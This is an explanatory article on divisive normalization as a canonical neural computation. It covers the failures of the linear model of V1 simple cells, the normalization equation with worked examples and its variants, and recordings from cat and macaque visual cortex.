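# Divisive normalization as a candidate canonical neural computation

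## Visual neurons, the linear model and where it failed

Divisive normalization is a mathematical model of how neurons respond to their inputs. In the model, a neuron's response equals the input that excites it, divided by the sum of a constant and the pooled activity of many neurons. Vision researchers proposed it around 1990 to explain recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In 2012 the neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued that the brain carries out this division in many areas and for many purposes, in animals as different as fruit flies and monkeys, and they called it a canonical neural computation. Normalization grew out of a simpler, linear model of V1 neurons.

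### From the eye to V1

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Researchers usually measure a neuron's response by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. In a typical experiment, a researcher places a fine electrode near a neuron in an animal's brain, shows the animal a pattern on a screen and counts the spikes. A visual neuron's firing rate depends mainly on the light in a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field.

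Visual signals begin in the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye. They travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and then to V1. LGN neurons have roughly round receptive fields. Some fire when a spot of light comes on in the centre of the field and others when it goes off, and the orientation of a line has little effect on either type.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped receptive fields in cat V1 with flashing bars and found neurons that fire strongly to a bar at one angle and hardly at all to a bar at right angles to it. Every angle has its own group of neurons that respond best to it, as CUNY's *V1 receptive fields*, part of an open textbook, explains. In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a V1 neuron might get its preferred angle by adding up the signals of LGN neurons whose round receptive fields lie in a row. A bar along the row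 would excite all of them at once, while a bar across it would excite only one or two. Clay Reid and José-Manuel Alonso confirmed the arrangement in 1995 by recording from LGN and V1 neurons at the same time.

Hubel and Wiesel called V1 neurons "simple cells" if their receptive fields have separate regions, some where light turning on excites the neuron and others where light turning off does. *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells* (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1998) puts them at around half of all V1 neurons. Most of the early argument about normalization concerned simple cells because they looked like the cortical neurons that a simple equation might describe.

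Experimenters moved from flashing bars to gratings, which are easier to describe with equations. A grating is a pattern of parallel light and dark bars, usually drifting, whose brightness varies as a sine wave. If the average brightness is $m$ and the brightness at some point is $l$, the local contrast at that point is $(l-m)/m$, and the contrast of the grating is the largest value this reaches. At 10% contrast, the bars are faint, with brightness between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average. At 100%, brightness ranges from black to twice the average. Experimenters change the contrast but keep the average fixed, because the retina adjusts its sensitivity to the average light level and this would affect the measurement.

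Two superimposed gratings of different orientations make a plaid. Plaids matter because adding enough gratings together can reproduce any image. A theory that correctly predicted a neuron's response to each grating, and to sums of gratings, would therefore predict its response to any image.

### The linear model

The linear model promised exactly that. It treats a simple cell as a device that takes the local contrast at every point of the image, multiplies it by a weight belonging to that point, and adds up the results:

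$$L=\sum_i w_i I_i, \qquad R=\max(0,\,L)$$

Here $I_i$ is the local contrast at point $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight, which is positive where light excites the neuron, negative where light inhibits it, and zero outside the receptive field. The full version also sums over the recent past, so it can account for neurons that respond to one direction of motion and not the other. The second step, rectification, sets negative values to zero because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. Neurons in the retina fire steadily at rest, so they can signal a negative value by firing more slowly, but simple cells are nearly silent at rest and cannot do this.

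A hypothetical neuron has a receptive field of three vertical strips with weights of −10, 20 and −10 spikes per second. A vertical grating at 25% contrast drifts across it until a light bar covers the middle strip and dark bars cover the outer two. The local contrasts are then −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Multiplying each by its weight gives 2.5, 5 and 2.5, which add up to a predicted firing rate of 10 spikes per second. The predicted rate is proportional to contrast, so it rises to 20 at 50% contrast and 40 at the maximum, 100%.

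The defining property of a linear system is superposition, which means that the response to a sum of stimuli is the sum of the responses to each. Adding a horizontal grating to the vertical one should therefore leave the neuron's firing unchanged, because the horizontal grating's light and dark bars cover each strip equally and cancel. If a grating tilted slightly from vertical evokes 6 spikes per second alone and a vertical grating evokes 10, the two together should evoke 16, provided the two responses peak at the same moment. Stimuli outside the three strips should have no effect, because the weights there are zero.

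The linear model did well for a long time. In 1979 De Valois and colleagues used checkerboards to test it against a rival theory, in which simple cells detect edges. The edges of a checkerboard run along its rows and columns, but its strongest component gratings run along the diagonals. An edge detector should respond best when the rows or columns are at its preferred orientation. The neurons instead responded best when a diagonal was at their preferred orientation, as the linear model predicted.

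A year earlier, Movshon and colleagues had measured how simple cells respond to gratings, used the responses to predict the cells' weights, and compared the predictions with weights measured using flashed bars. The shapes agreed well, but the team compared only the shapes, after scaling one set of weights to match the other. Carandini and colleagues point out that a linear neuron should need no such scaling, because its sensitivity should be the same for every stimulus. In other comparisons of this kind, too, the linear model correctly predicted which stimuli a neuron responds to but not how strongly it responds.

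### Three observations that broke it

The first discrepancy is contrast saturation, in which a neuron's response levels off as contrast rises. Carandini and colleagues describe a simple cell that fired only slightly more at 100% contrast than at 50%, whereas the linear model predicts that the response should double.

Cross-orientation suppression is the drop in a neuron's response to its preferred grating when a second grating of another orientation, the mask, is superimposed on it. The mask can suppress the response even if it evokes none alone. With a mask at right angles and 50% contrast, one cell responded to its preferred grating only when that grating's contrast was high.

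Surround suppression is the drop in a neuron's response when a stimulus is present outside the region that can excite the neuron. V1 neurons sum input across the centre of the receptive field, then fire less as the pattern spreads into the surround. According to *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*, this effect probably contributes to many context effects in perception.

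Small repairs to the linear model do not remove these failures. Saturation depends on the contrast of the stimulus, not the neuron's firing rate. Carandini and colleagues show a cell's responses to three gratings with bars of different widths. Two of the gratings evoked fewer spikes than the third, yet the responses to all three flattened in the same way as contrast rose. A maximum firing rate would not explain this, because responses would then level off at the same rate for every grating.

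Rectification makes the linear model's predictions about contrast worse. If a neuron needs some minimum input before it fires, say 5 units, then inputs of 10 and 20 leave 5 and 15, and doubling the contrast should triple the response. Negative weights also can't explain why a mask suppresses the response. As a mask drifts, its bars pass over positive and negative regions in turn, so in a linear neuron the mask would alternately raise and lower the response, but experimenters measured steady suppression.

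Responses to plaids also fall short of the linear prediction when both gratings excite the neuron. Gizzi and colleagues found in 1990 that simple cells responded to such plaids at about two thirds of the predicted level, on average. *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex* (Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, 2023) describes the typical response to several stimuli together as close to the average of the responses to each. For two equally effective stimuli, that would be half the sum, a bigger shortfall than Gizzi and colleagues measured. The strength of the effect varies from neuron to neuron, with a similar spread in mice, cats and macaques. Zayyad and colleagues use "normalization" to mean this observed departure from a sum. The normalization model is a specific explanation of it, and a neuron can show the departure even if nothing in its circuit performs a division.

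### The proposals of 1988 to 1992

The linear model had explained too much to abandon. In 1988, the vision scientist John Robson suggested that its weighted sum was sound and that a further stage, which lowers a neuron's sensitivity when contrast is high, could account for the model's failures. Two groups then turned his suggestion into equations.

Duane Albrecht and Wilson Geisler published their model in 1991, in a paper on motion and contrast. One problem they addressed was that the linear model predicted too large a response to gratings drifting in the direction a simple cell responds to least, when the prediction was based on the cell's responses to gratings flickering in place. Adding a control on sensitivity removes most of the excess. Albrecht and Geisler took no firm position on where in the brain the controlling signal comes from.

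Heeger published a first version of his model in 1991 and a fuller account, which gave normalization its name, a year later. In *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, Heeger (1992) proposed that neurons in V1 (the striate cortex) inhibit one another, so that each neuron's response is divided by the pooled activity of many. Raising the contrast of a grating then raises the divisor along with the input, and a mask that does not excite the neuron itself still raises the divisor by exciting others in the pool. Heeger reported no new recordings, but he reviewed existing measurements and showed that the revised model could account for considerably more of them than the linear one. That was a good reason to take the model seriously, but he already knew most of those measurements when he built it, and the harder tests came later.

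Dividing by a pooled signal was not new even then, and Carandini and Heeger cite several precursors. Physiologists working on the retina had used the same kind of formula since the 1960s for light adaptation, in which brighter surroundings make a light-sensitive cell proportionally less sensitive. In 1983 Werner Reichardt, Tomaso Poggio and Karl Hausen used one to explain how a fly's response to a moving object can stay the same whatever the object's size. Bruce McNaughton and Richard Morris included division in their 1987 account of associative memory in the hippocampus, the recall of a whole pattern from a part of it. Stephen Grossberg had spent years studying networks of competing neurons that behave in much the same way. Perhaps so many people arrived at a ratio because brains compute ratios. But a ratio is also about the simplest formula that rises and then levels off, so anyone with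 saturating data is likely to try one.

### What "canonical" means

Carandini and Heeger use "canonical neural computation" for a standard operation that the brain applies in many areas to different problems. They distinguish it from a canonical microcircuit, a wiring pattern that anatomists find repeated across the cortex. Different brain areas or species may use different circuits to carry out the same canonical computation.

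Carandini and Heeger give two established examples of canonical neural computations. The first is linear filtering, the weighted sum already described. In V1 the weights apply to points in an image; in the auditory system they apply to sound frequencies over the last fraction of a second, and in the touch system to places on the skin. The second is exponentiation, which raises an input to a power and acts as a soft threshold. Suppose a neuron's input is 10 for its preferred orientation and 5 for another. Squaring turns these into 100 and 25, so a twofold difference becomes fourfold and the neuron is more selective than its input. Carandini and Heeger also find exponentiation at the level of whole networks, for instance in the mechanism that triggers eye and limb movements once activity is high enough. They proposed normalization as a third canonical computation.

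More recent work keeps to this reading. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* describes normalization as a computation that various mechanisms could carry out, and lists applications to higher-level vision, smell, hearing, touch, attention, the combining of different senses, working memory and decision-making. How much a claim explains when it leaves the mechanism open is disputed. Because this claim is about the computation, finding different circuits in two areas would not refute it, but finding that responses in one area do not follow the division would count against it there.

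Recordings from V1 with gratings and plaids are the oldest evidence and the most direct test of whether responses follow the equation, but the model was designed around these stimuli. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* notes that many experiments had confirmed the model's importance for simple artificial patterns, while the field still lacked versions that were fitted to recorded spikes and usable on any image. Predicting responses to natural images is therefore a separate and harder test. Neither kind of recording can identify the circuit responsible. To do that, experimenters have to silence or stimulate particular neurons, and theorists have to show that networks of realistic neurons can produce a division at all. V1 may also have more than one form of normalization, since *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in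 macaque V1* reports clear differences between groups of neurons in the scale, tuning and timing of their normalization.

Calling divisive normalization "canonical" requires evidence from recordings in other brain areas and other species. It also requires measurements of perception and choice, because division in the brain should affect behaviour. Theoretical work on what division is useful for could help explain why evolution might have arrived at it repeatedly. In artificial neural networks, unlike in animals, researchers can add or remove the division and measure how performance changes.

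## The normalization equation and what it predicts

Normalization keeps the linear model's weighted sum and adds a power and a division. The standard equation for the firing rate $R_j$ of neuron $j$ is

$$R_j=\gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+\sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

$D_j$ is the driving input of neuron $j$ and determines which stimuli the neuron is selective for. In V1, it is the rectified weighted sum from the linear model. The sum in the denominator runs over the normalization pool, a large set of neurons with different preferences that includes neuron $j$. Each neuron contributes its driving input to this sum, not its final response.

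The other three symbols are constants that researchers fit to recordings. The constant $\gamma$ scales the response. The exponent $n$ exaggerates differences between strong and weak inputs; in V1 it is usually between 1 and 3.5, and about 2 on average. Heeger fixed it at 2 in *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators* (1993). The semi-saturation constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero when the screen is blank and determines how active the pool must be before the division has much effect.

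The name comes from normalizing a vector, which means dividing it by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, the square root of 3² + 4², so normalizing it gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1. With $n=2$ and $\sigma=0$, two neurons with driving inputs of 3 and 4 would respond at 9/25 and 16/25 of $\gamma$, the squares of 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling both inputs would change neither response, because the responses depend only on the ratio of the inputs. When $\sigma$ is positive, the responses also depend on the overall strength of the inputs, and inputs that are small compared with $\sigma$ give small responses.

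Each neuron's own input is part of the sum it is divided by, so the fraction is always less than 1 and the neuron's firing rate stays below $\gamma$ however strong the stimulus is.

### One grating

Raising the contrast $c$ of a grating scales every neuron's driving input by the same factor, so the pool's total grows as $c^n$. The total also depends on the grating's orientation, unless the pool contains neurons of every preference in equal numbers. Modellers usually assume that it does. As *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* explains, a grating of any orientation would then activate about as many neurons as any other, and the suppression would depend on contrast alone. With units chosen so that the total is exactly $c^n$, and with the neuron's own share of it absorbed into $\gamma$, the equation for a neuron shown its preferred grating becomes

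$$R=\gamma\,\frac{c^n}{\sigma^n+c^n}$$

When $c=\sigma$ the response is half of $\gamma$, which is why $\sigma$ is called the semi-saturation constant.

Suppose a neuron has $\gamma=100$ spikes per second, $\sigma=20\%$ and $n=2$. These are ordinary values. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, fitted this curve to 75 individually recorded neurons in cat V1 and found a median semi-saturation contrast of 20% and a median exponent of 2.2. At 10% contrast the example neuron fires at 100 × 100/(400 + 100), or 20 spikes per second. At 20, 40 and 80% it fires at 50, 80 and 94. The last doubling of contrast adds only 14 spikes per second, whereas the linear model would double the rate. At very low contrast the response grows almost as the square of contrast, so going from 2.5% to 5% nearly quadruples it.

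Tilting the grating so that it drives the neuron half as strongly cuts the numerator to a quarter, because the drive is squared. The denominator stays the same, because the tilted grating excites other members of the pool as much as the first grating excited this one. The responses are 5, 12.5, 20 and 23.5 spikes per second, a quarter of the earlier values at every contrast, and the neuron still reaches half its maximum for this grating at 20% contrast. Its response levels off at about 25 spikes per second, although it can fire at 94.

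If a neuron's response were divided only by its own input, tilting the grating would be equivalent to halving the contrast. Responses to the tilted grating would then be 6, 20, 50 and 80, reaching half the maximum at 40% contrast. The neuron would also become less selective as contrast rose. Its preferred grating would evoke over three times the response of the tilted one at 10% contrast, but only 1.2 times at 80%. Pooling over other neurons keeps this ratio at four to one at every contrast and makes saturation depend on the contrast of the stimulus rather than the neuron's firing rate.

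### Two gratings in the same place

A mask at right angles to the preferred grating adds nothing to the neuron's driving input, but it excites other neurons in the pool. Hardly any neuron responds to both gratings, so the pool's total is the sum of their separate contributions. With $c_t$ for the contrast of the preferred grating and $c_m$ for that of the mask,

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{c_t^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+c_t^{\,n}+c_m^{\,n}}$$

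A 40% mask cuts the response to a 20% grating from 50 to about 17 (400/2400 of the maximum of 100). The mask acts like a larger semi-saturation constant. It effectively raises the squared constant in the denominator from 400 to 400 + 1600, whose square root is about 45, so the neuron now needs a grating contrast of about 45% to reach half its maximum.

| Contrast of grating | Preferred grating | Tilted grating, half the drive | Preferred grating with 40% mask |
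|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 50 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 40% | 80 | 20 | 44 |
| 80% | 94 | 23.5 | 76 |

The mask removes three quarters of the response at 10% contrast and a fifth at 80%. If it instead subtracted the same 33 spikes per second at every contrast, the neuron would be silent at 10% and fire 61 spikes per second at 80%. To tell division from subtraction, an experimenter therefore needs to measure the whole contrast curve with and without the mask, rather than the response at a single contrast.

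A flickering grating is also the sum of two gratings that drift in opposite directions, each at half the contrast. It contributes $(c/2)^2+(c/2)^2$, or $c^2/2$, to the pool, half as much as a drifting grating with the same contrast. Heeger used this difference to explain why the linear model overestimates responses to gratings drifting in a simple cell's least effective direction. The model's prediction is based on responses to flickering gratings, which are divided by a smaller number. In the example, the denominators for flickering and drifting gratings are 450 and 500 at 10% contrast, and 3600 and 6800 at 80%, so the overestimate should grow with contrast.

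### A pool wider than the receptive field

If the pool includes neurons whose receptive fields lie outside that of neuron $j$, a stimulus in those outer fields adds to the denominator but not the numerator. The equation then predicts surround suppression in the same way it predicts the effect of a mask, and *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* uses essentially the same equation for both.

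The usual experiment widens a circular patch of grating step by step. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, described the response to a patch of diameter $x$ as a ratio of two bell-shaped sensitivity profiles, a narrow one for the excitatory centre and a wide one for the suppressive surround:

$$R(x)=\frac{k_c\,L_c(x)}{1+k_s\,L_s(x)}$$

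$L_c$ and $L_s$ are the squares of the amount of each profile that the patch covers. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, each is

$$L(x)=\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^{x/w}e^{-y^2}\,dy\right)^{2}$$

where $w$ is the width of the profile. The gains $k_c$ and $k_s$ set the strengths of the two signals. Dividing the top and bottom of the normalization equation by $\sigma^n$ puts it in this form, with $k_s=(c/\sigma)^n$ and $k_c=\gamma(c/\sigma)^n$. For the example neuron $k_s$ is 0.25 at 10% contrast and 4 at 40%. Suppose its centre has a width of 1° of visual angle and its pool a width of 3°, close to the ratio of 3.2 that Cavanaugh and colleagues measured between surround and centre in macaques.

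| Patch diameter | 10% contrast | 40% contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 7 | 95 |
| 1° | 17 | 186 |
| 2° | 22 | 146 |
| 3° | 21 | 104 |
| 6° | 20 | 81 |

At 40% contrast, the response rises until the patch roughly fills the centre, then falls by more than half as the patch spreads over the rest of the pool. The largest patches give almost the same responses as the gratings in the earlier calculations, 20 and 80 spikes per second, because those gratings covered the whole pool. Smaller patches leave much of the pool inactive, so they can drive the neuron above 100 spikes per second, which was the maximum only for gratings that cover the whole pool.

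The patch size that produces the largest response is also larger at low contrast, 2° compared with 1°. An experimenter who used this size to measure the receptive field would conclude that the field had grown, although the widths of the centre and the pool are fixed. At 10% contrast the denominator stays close to 1, so covering the edges of the centre increases the response more than the pool reduces it. Cavanaugh and colleagues explain the reported changes in receptive-field size this way, but their version lets the gains of the centre and the pool change independently with contrast, whereas the normalization equation requires both to grow as $c^n$.

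### Exciting alone, suppressing in company

The orthogonal mask was a special case because it did not excite the neuron at all. Many second stimuli excite it a little. The arithmetic is simplest with $n=1$:

$$R=\gamma\,\frac{w_1c_1+w_2c_2}{\sigma+c_1+c_2}$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how strongly each stimulus drives the neuron. With $w_1=1$, $w_2=0.2$, and still $\gamma=100$ and $\sigma=20\%$, the first stimulus alone at 40% contrast evokes 67 spikes per second, and the second alone at the same contrast evokes 100 × 8/60, or 13. Presented together, each at 40%, they evoke 48. Adding the second stimulus therefore reduces the response to the first by more than a quarter, even though the second excites the neuron on its own.

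Whether the second stimulus excites or suppresses depends on how fast the neuron is already firing. If $R_1$ is the response to the first stimulus alone, the equation can be rearranged as

$$R=\frac{(\sigma+c_1)\,R_1+c_2\,(\gamma w_2)}{\sigma+c_1+c_2}$$

This is a weighted average of $R_1$ and $\gamma w_2$, the rate the second stimulus would evoke at unlimited contrast, which here is 20. Adding the second stimulus therefore moves the response towards 20. The response rises from 9 to 16 when the first stimulus is at 2% contrast, stays at 20 when it is at 5%, and falls when it is at 40%. A fixed inhibitory connection could not do this, because it would lower the response in all three cases.

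### Averaging and winner-take-all

A brain area does not read out one neuron at a time, and the equation also predicts the responses of a whole population to a plaid. Busse and colleagues wrote the response of neurons with preferred orientation $\theta$ as

$$R(\theta)=\gamma\,\frac{c_1^{\,n}G_1(\theta)+c_2^{\,n}G_2(\theta)}{\sigma^n+c_{\mathrm{rms}}^{\,n}},\qquad c_{\mathrm{rms}}=\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2}$$

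$G_1$ and $G_2$ are bell curves, each centred on the orientation of one grating. They describe the profile of activity that the grating evokes across the population. With $n=2$ the denominator is the familiar $\sigma^2+c_1^2+c_2^2$. Every neuron is divided by the same number, including the many that prefer neither grating, so the response to the plaid is always a weighted sum of the two profiles. For $n=2$ the weight on the first grating, relative to its profile when shown alone, is

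$$\frac{\sigma^2+c_1^2}{\sigma^2+c_1^2+c_2^2}$$

When two gratings each have 40% contrast, each gets a weight of 0.56. The population response has two peaks of 44 spikes per second, whereas either grating alone would produce one peak of 80. As the contrasts rise further above $\sigma$, the weights approach one half and the population response approaches the average of the two single responses. With two gratings of 5% contrast, the weights are 0.94, so the response is nearly the sum of the two single responses. Averaging is therefore a high-contrast limit of the equation, and Busse and colleagues call the whole regime equal summation.

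The outcome is quite different when the two gratings have unequal contrasts. Alone, a 12% grating evokes a peak of 26 spikes per second and a 50% grating evokes a peak of 86. Superimposed, they evoke peaks of about 5 and 82. The population responds nearly as if only the stronger grating were present, an effect called winner-take-all competition. This happens because squaring turns a contrast ratio of about four to one into a ratio of about seventeen to one in the numerator, and because the stronger grating contributes most of the denominator, which divides both responses.

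The same constants produce near-averaging for one pair of contrasts, near-total suppression for another, and every gradation between, so the model needs no switch between two modes. The result does not depend on choosing convenient constants. With the median values that Busse and colleagues fitted to populations in cat V1 ($\sigma$ of about 13% and $n$ of 1.5), the 12% grating keeps 21% of its response. With $n=1$ and $\sigma=20\%$, it keeps 45%. Division alone therefore favours the stronger grating, and a larger exponent sharpens the competition.

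The competition could affect any area that receives its input from V1. Busse and colleagues simulated a neuron in MT, an area specialized for visual motion. The neuron added up V1 responses to signal the direction of the whole plaid. When one of the plaid's gratings had 25% contrast and the other 75%, the neuron mostly signaled the direction of the higher-contrast grating instead of the plaid's.

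Averaging across neurons also changes the apparent constants. If one neuron has a $\sigma$ of 10% and another has a $\sigma$ of 40%, both with $n=2$, their average responses at 10, 20, 40 and 80% contrast are 28, 50, 72 and 89% of the maximum. A single neuron with an exponent of about 1.4 would give nearly the same curve. Busse and colleagues also got an exponent of 1.4 when they averaged the curves of their 75 neurons, although the median exponent was 2.2. The populations they measured directly had an exponent of about 1.0. An exponent fitted to pooled signals, such as those from a brain scanner, can therefore be far from that of the underlying neurons.

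### Variants, and what they cost

Most published versions of the model are special cases of a longer equation:

$$R_j=\gamma\,\frac{\left(\sum_k w_{jk}I_k\right)^n+\beta}{\sigma^n+\left(\sum_k\alpha_{jk}I_k^{\,m}\right)^p}$$

The signals $I_k$ arrive from the previous stage, and the weights $w_{jk}$ combine them into the driving input. The new symbols are the pool weights $\alpha_{jk}$, the baseline $\beta$ and the extra exponents $m$ and $p$. Each helps the equation describe real neurons but also makes it more flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model.

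The pool weights have the largest effect on what the equation predicts. They let nearby neurons count for more than distant ones, as surround suppression requires, and can also give more weight to neurons with similar preferences (a tuned pool). Suppose neurons that prefer the orthogonal mask have a quarter of the usual weight. The 40% mask then cuts the example response from 50 to 33 instead of 17. Weights between 0 and 1 can produce any response from 50 to 17, so a single measurement with one mask is enough to set the weight but not to test the model. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* reports orientation-specific weights in a flexible model trained on the responses of V1 neurons to natural stimuli.

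Other choices about the pool have different benefits. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* adds a scaling term for each neuron, because some neurons show much more suppression than others. In *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, the weights in the pool match the preferences of the neighbouring neurons. If the neighbours all prefer one category of object, the equation predicts that an object from that category will dominate the response to a pair, giving winner-take-all behaviour even at equal contrast. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* gives the pool the same spatial extent as the driving input. This greatly reduces the number of parameters, but a pool no wider than the receptive field can't explain surround suppression in the way derived above.

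The baseline accounts for neurons that fire at rest, and its effect depends on where it is added. The longer equation adds it after the exponent. If a baseline of 10 is instead added to the driving input before squaring, the example neuron fires at 25 spikes per second to a blank screen, 125 to a 40% grating and 119 to an 80% grating. The response peaks and then falls as contrast rises, which the basic equation does not allow for a single grating. Some V1 neurons behave this way, and Sawada and Petrov, in *Identifying Falsifiable Predictions of the Divisive Normalization Model of V1 Neurons*, show that the model can reproduce this if the baseline is high enough. A negative baseline added before the exponent acts as a threshold.

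If the numerator and denominator have separate exponents, the response no longer has to level off. At high contrast it varies roughly as $c$ raised to the numerator's exponent minus the denominator's total exponent. If the numerator's exponent is larger, the response never fully levels off, and if the denominator's is larger, the response eventually falls. Either result would have counted against the basic equation.

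Some modellers apply the exponent after the division. *Interaction between steady-state visually evoked potentials at nearby flicker frequencies* takes this form from a 1997 model by Carandini and colleagues:

$$R=\left(L\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c^2}}\right)^{n}$$

Squaring this fraction gives back $c^2/(\sigma^2+c^2)$, so the two versions have the same contrast curve for $n=2$. For $n=1$ the curves differ, and a neuron with a $\sigma$ of 20% would reach half its maximum at about 12% contrast, so values of $\sigma$ from papers that use different forms are not directly comparable. The flicker study also lets $\sigma$ vary with flicker rate and gives $L$ a separate value for each of the seven rates, which makes ten free parameters for 28 stimulus conditions.

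Pooling over time lets recent stimuli affect the response. *Cascaded Effects of Spatial Adaptation in the Early Visual System* averages the denominator over all the stimuli in a sequence, weighting each by its probability. After a long run of 40% gratings, the example denominator would be 2000, and a 20% grating would evoke 20 spikes per second instead of 50. After a long run of 10% gratings, the same 20% grating would evoke 80. The modeler is free to choose how far back to average, although that paper limits this freedom by holding $\sigma$ and $n$ fixed between its two conditions.

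Delay also matters over shorter times. In Heeger's simulations, the pool's signal returns as feedback, which must be averaged over time to keep the network from oscillating. The division therefore takes a moment to build up, so a neuron fires a burst when a stimulus appears, and this burst is shorter at high contrast than at low contrast. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* gives the excitation and normalization signals separate parameters, so their time courses can be fitted independently.

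A simpler model can sometimes fit nearly as well. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* analyzed human brain scans and found that adding an untuned pool barely improved predictions, partly because every model compared already raised its output to a power. A power below 1 flattens a rising curve much as division does, so saturation alone is weak evidence for a pool.

Reusing the constants limits this flexibility. Sawada and Petrov (2017) argue in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons* that parameters may differ between neurons but must stay fixed for any one neuron across stimuli. They reviewed 30 known phenomena and qualitatively reproduced dozens of experiments in simulation with a standard set of parameters. For the example neuron, the responses to one grating at several contrasts determine $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $n$. If the pool is untuned, no parameters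 are then left to adjust, so the equation has to predict the whole curve with the mask. Similarly, the population model of Busse and colleagues uses the same five parameters for all combinations of contrasts, whereas a model with freely chosen weights on the two gratings needs 21.

Even the baseline can be tested, because it affects several measurements at once. Sawada and Petrov show that in simple cells this one parameter determines whether the receptive field has measurable inhibitory regions, whether responses fall at the highest contrasts, and whether tuning for the width of a grating's bars broadens or narrows as contrast decreases. The model therefore predicts two groups of simple cells, one with inhibitory regions, falling responses and tuning that broadens at low contrast, and another with no inhibitory regions, no falling responses and tuning that narrows. A simple cell with inhibitory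 regions whose responses never fell at high contrast would count against the model.

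## Recordings from V1 neurons shown gratings and plaids

Errors in the normalization equation are easiest to detect when a single model has to account for responses to many different stimuli. In 1997 Carandini and colleagues ran this kind of test on simple cells in macaque V1. Anaesthesia and a muscle relaxant kept the animals' eyes still, so each stimulus fell on the same part of the retina every time. The stimuli were single drifting gratings, plaids, and gratings embedded in full-screen flickering noise.

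Noise is a useful mask because it contains every orientation. It excites the whole normalization pool but gives any one neuron only brief, scattered input. It therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the denominator of the equation and should shift the contrast curve the same way an orthogonal grating does.

Carandini and colleagues derived a formula for each kind of stimulus from the same model and fitted the formulas to the recorded firing. The formulas fit well. An alternative model did much worse. In it, a neuron adds up its input as in the linear model and then compresses its own total, so that each further increase in input adds less to the response. This makes responses level off, but an orthogonal mask adds nothing to the neuron's total, so the alternative model predicts no suppression from it. It also wrongly makes saturation depend on the neuron's firing rate instead of the contrast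 of the stimulus.

Tolhurst and Heeger (1997), in *Comparison of contrast-normalization and threshold models of the responses of simple cells*, used data from cats to compare normalization with a linear model that has a firing threshold. Normalization usually fitted slightly better. The small difference makes sense because the denominator in the normalization model hardly changes when total contrast is fixed. Division then explains little of the variation in responses, and a threshold can account for much of the rest.

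### Responses that speed up with contrast

The 1997 model also made predictions about timing, which the basic equation leaves out. It treats the neuron as a leaky electrical circuit, in which activity in the pool increases the leak. If $V$ is the neuron's voltage, $I$ the driving current, $C$ the membrane's capacity to store charge and $g$ its leakiness, or conductance, then

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt}=I-gV$$

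With a steady input the voltage settles at $I/g$, so the pool divides the response. The time it takes to settle is proportional to $C/g$, so a leak that halves the response also halves the delay. For an input that rises and falls $f$ times per second, the size of the response is

$$\frac{I}{\sqrt{g^2+(2\pi fC)^2}}$$

Doubling $g$ nearly halves the response when $f$ is low but hardly changes it when $f$ is high, because the second term then dominates. Raising the contrast should therefore make responses earlier and shift the neuron's preference towards faster gratings.

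Earlier recordings that Carandini and colleagues reviewed agree with both predictions. In cat V1, responses to a grating drifting at two cycles per second came about 47 milliseconds earlier at high contrast than at low contrast, while in the LGN the difference was less than 20 milliseconds. In macaque V1, the fastest flicker that neurons could follow rose from around 10 cycles per second at low contrast to around 30 at 64% contrast, while the limit for LGN neurons barely changed.

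The basic equation does not predict this effect. If the pool is untuned, it divides responses to slow and fast gratings by the same number, so the neuron's preferred temporal frequency should be the same at every contrast. *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1* (Camillo, Ahmadlou and Heimel, 2020) reports that in anaesthetized mice, the median preferred temporal frequency rose from 1.2 cycles per second at 10% contrast to 2.9 at 90%. An equation with one semi-saturation constant and one exponent roughly matched the population's responses but did not reproduce the shift. The leaky-membrane version at least predicts a shift in the right direction.

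### Two gratings across a population

Most early tests used gratings chosen to suit the neuron being recorded, but most V1 neurons prefer neither of the gratings in a given plaid. Busse and colleagues recorded from many neurons at once, using a grid of 100 electrodes that covered 16 square millimetres of V1 in anaesthetized cats. They sorted the recording sites into 12 groups by preferred orientation. For any plaid, two groups each preferred one of its gratings and the other ten preferred neither. Nobody knew whether the equation held for those ten.

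With single gratings, raising the contrast made the population's profile of activity taller without changing its width. A model based on this assumption explained 98.5% of the variance on average. The profile would have narrowed as contrast rose if sharply tuned neurons had responded only at high contrast, but in a separate sample of 75 neurons, the team found no relation between how sharply a neuron was tuned and how sensitive it was to contrast.

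They described the population response to each plaid as a weighted sum of the responses to its two gratings shown alone. In one experiment, when both gratings had 12% contrast, each had a weight of 0.77. When one had 50% contrast instead, its weight was 0.92 and the weight of the 12% grating fell to 0.02, although that grating evoked a large response by itself.

Weighting the two gratings equally gave a fit quality of 94% when their contrasts were similar, but only 82% otherwise. Ignoring the weaker grating gave 73% for similar contrasts and 92% otherwise. The normalization equation reached about 92% in both cases with one set of constants, close to the 94% achieved by a model with weights fitted separately to each pair of contrasts.

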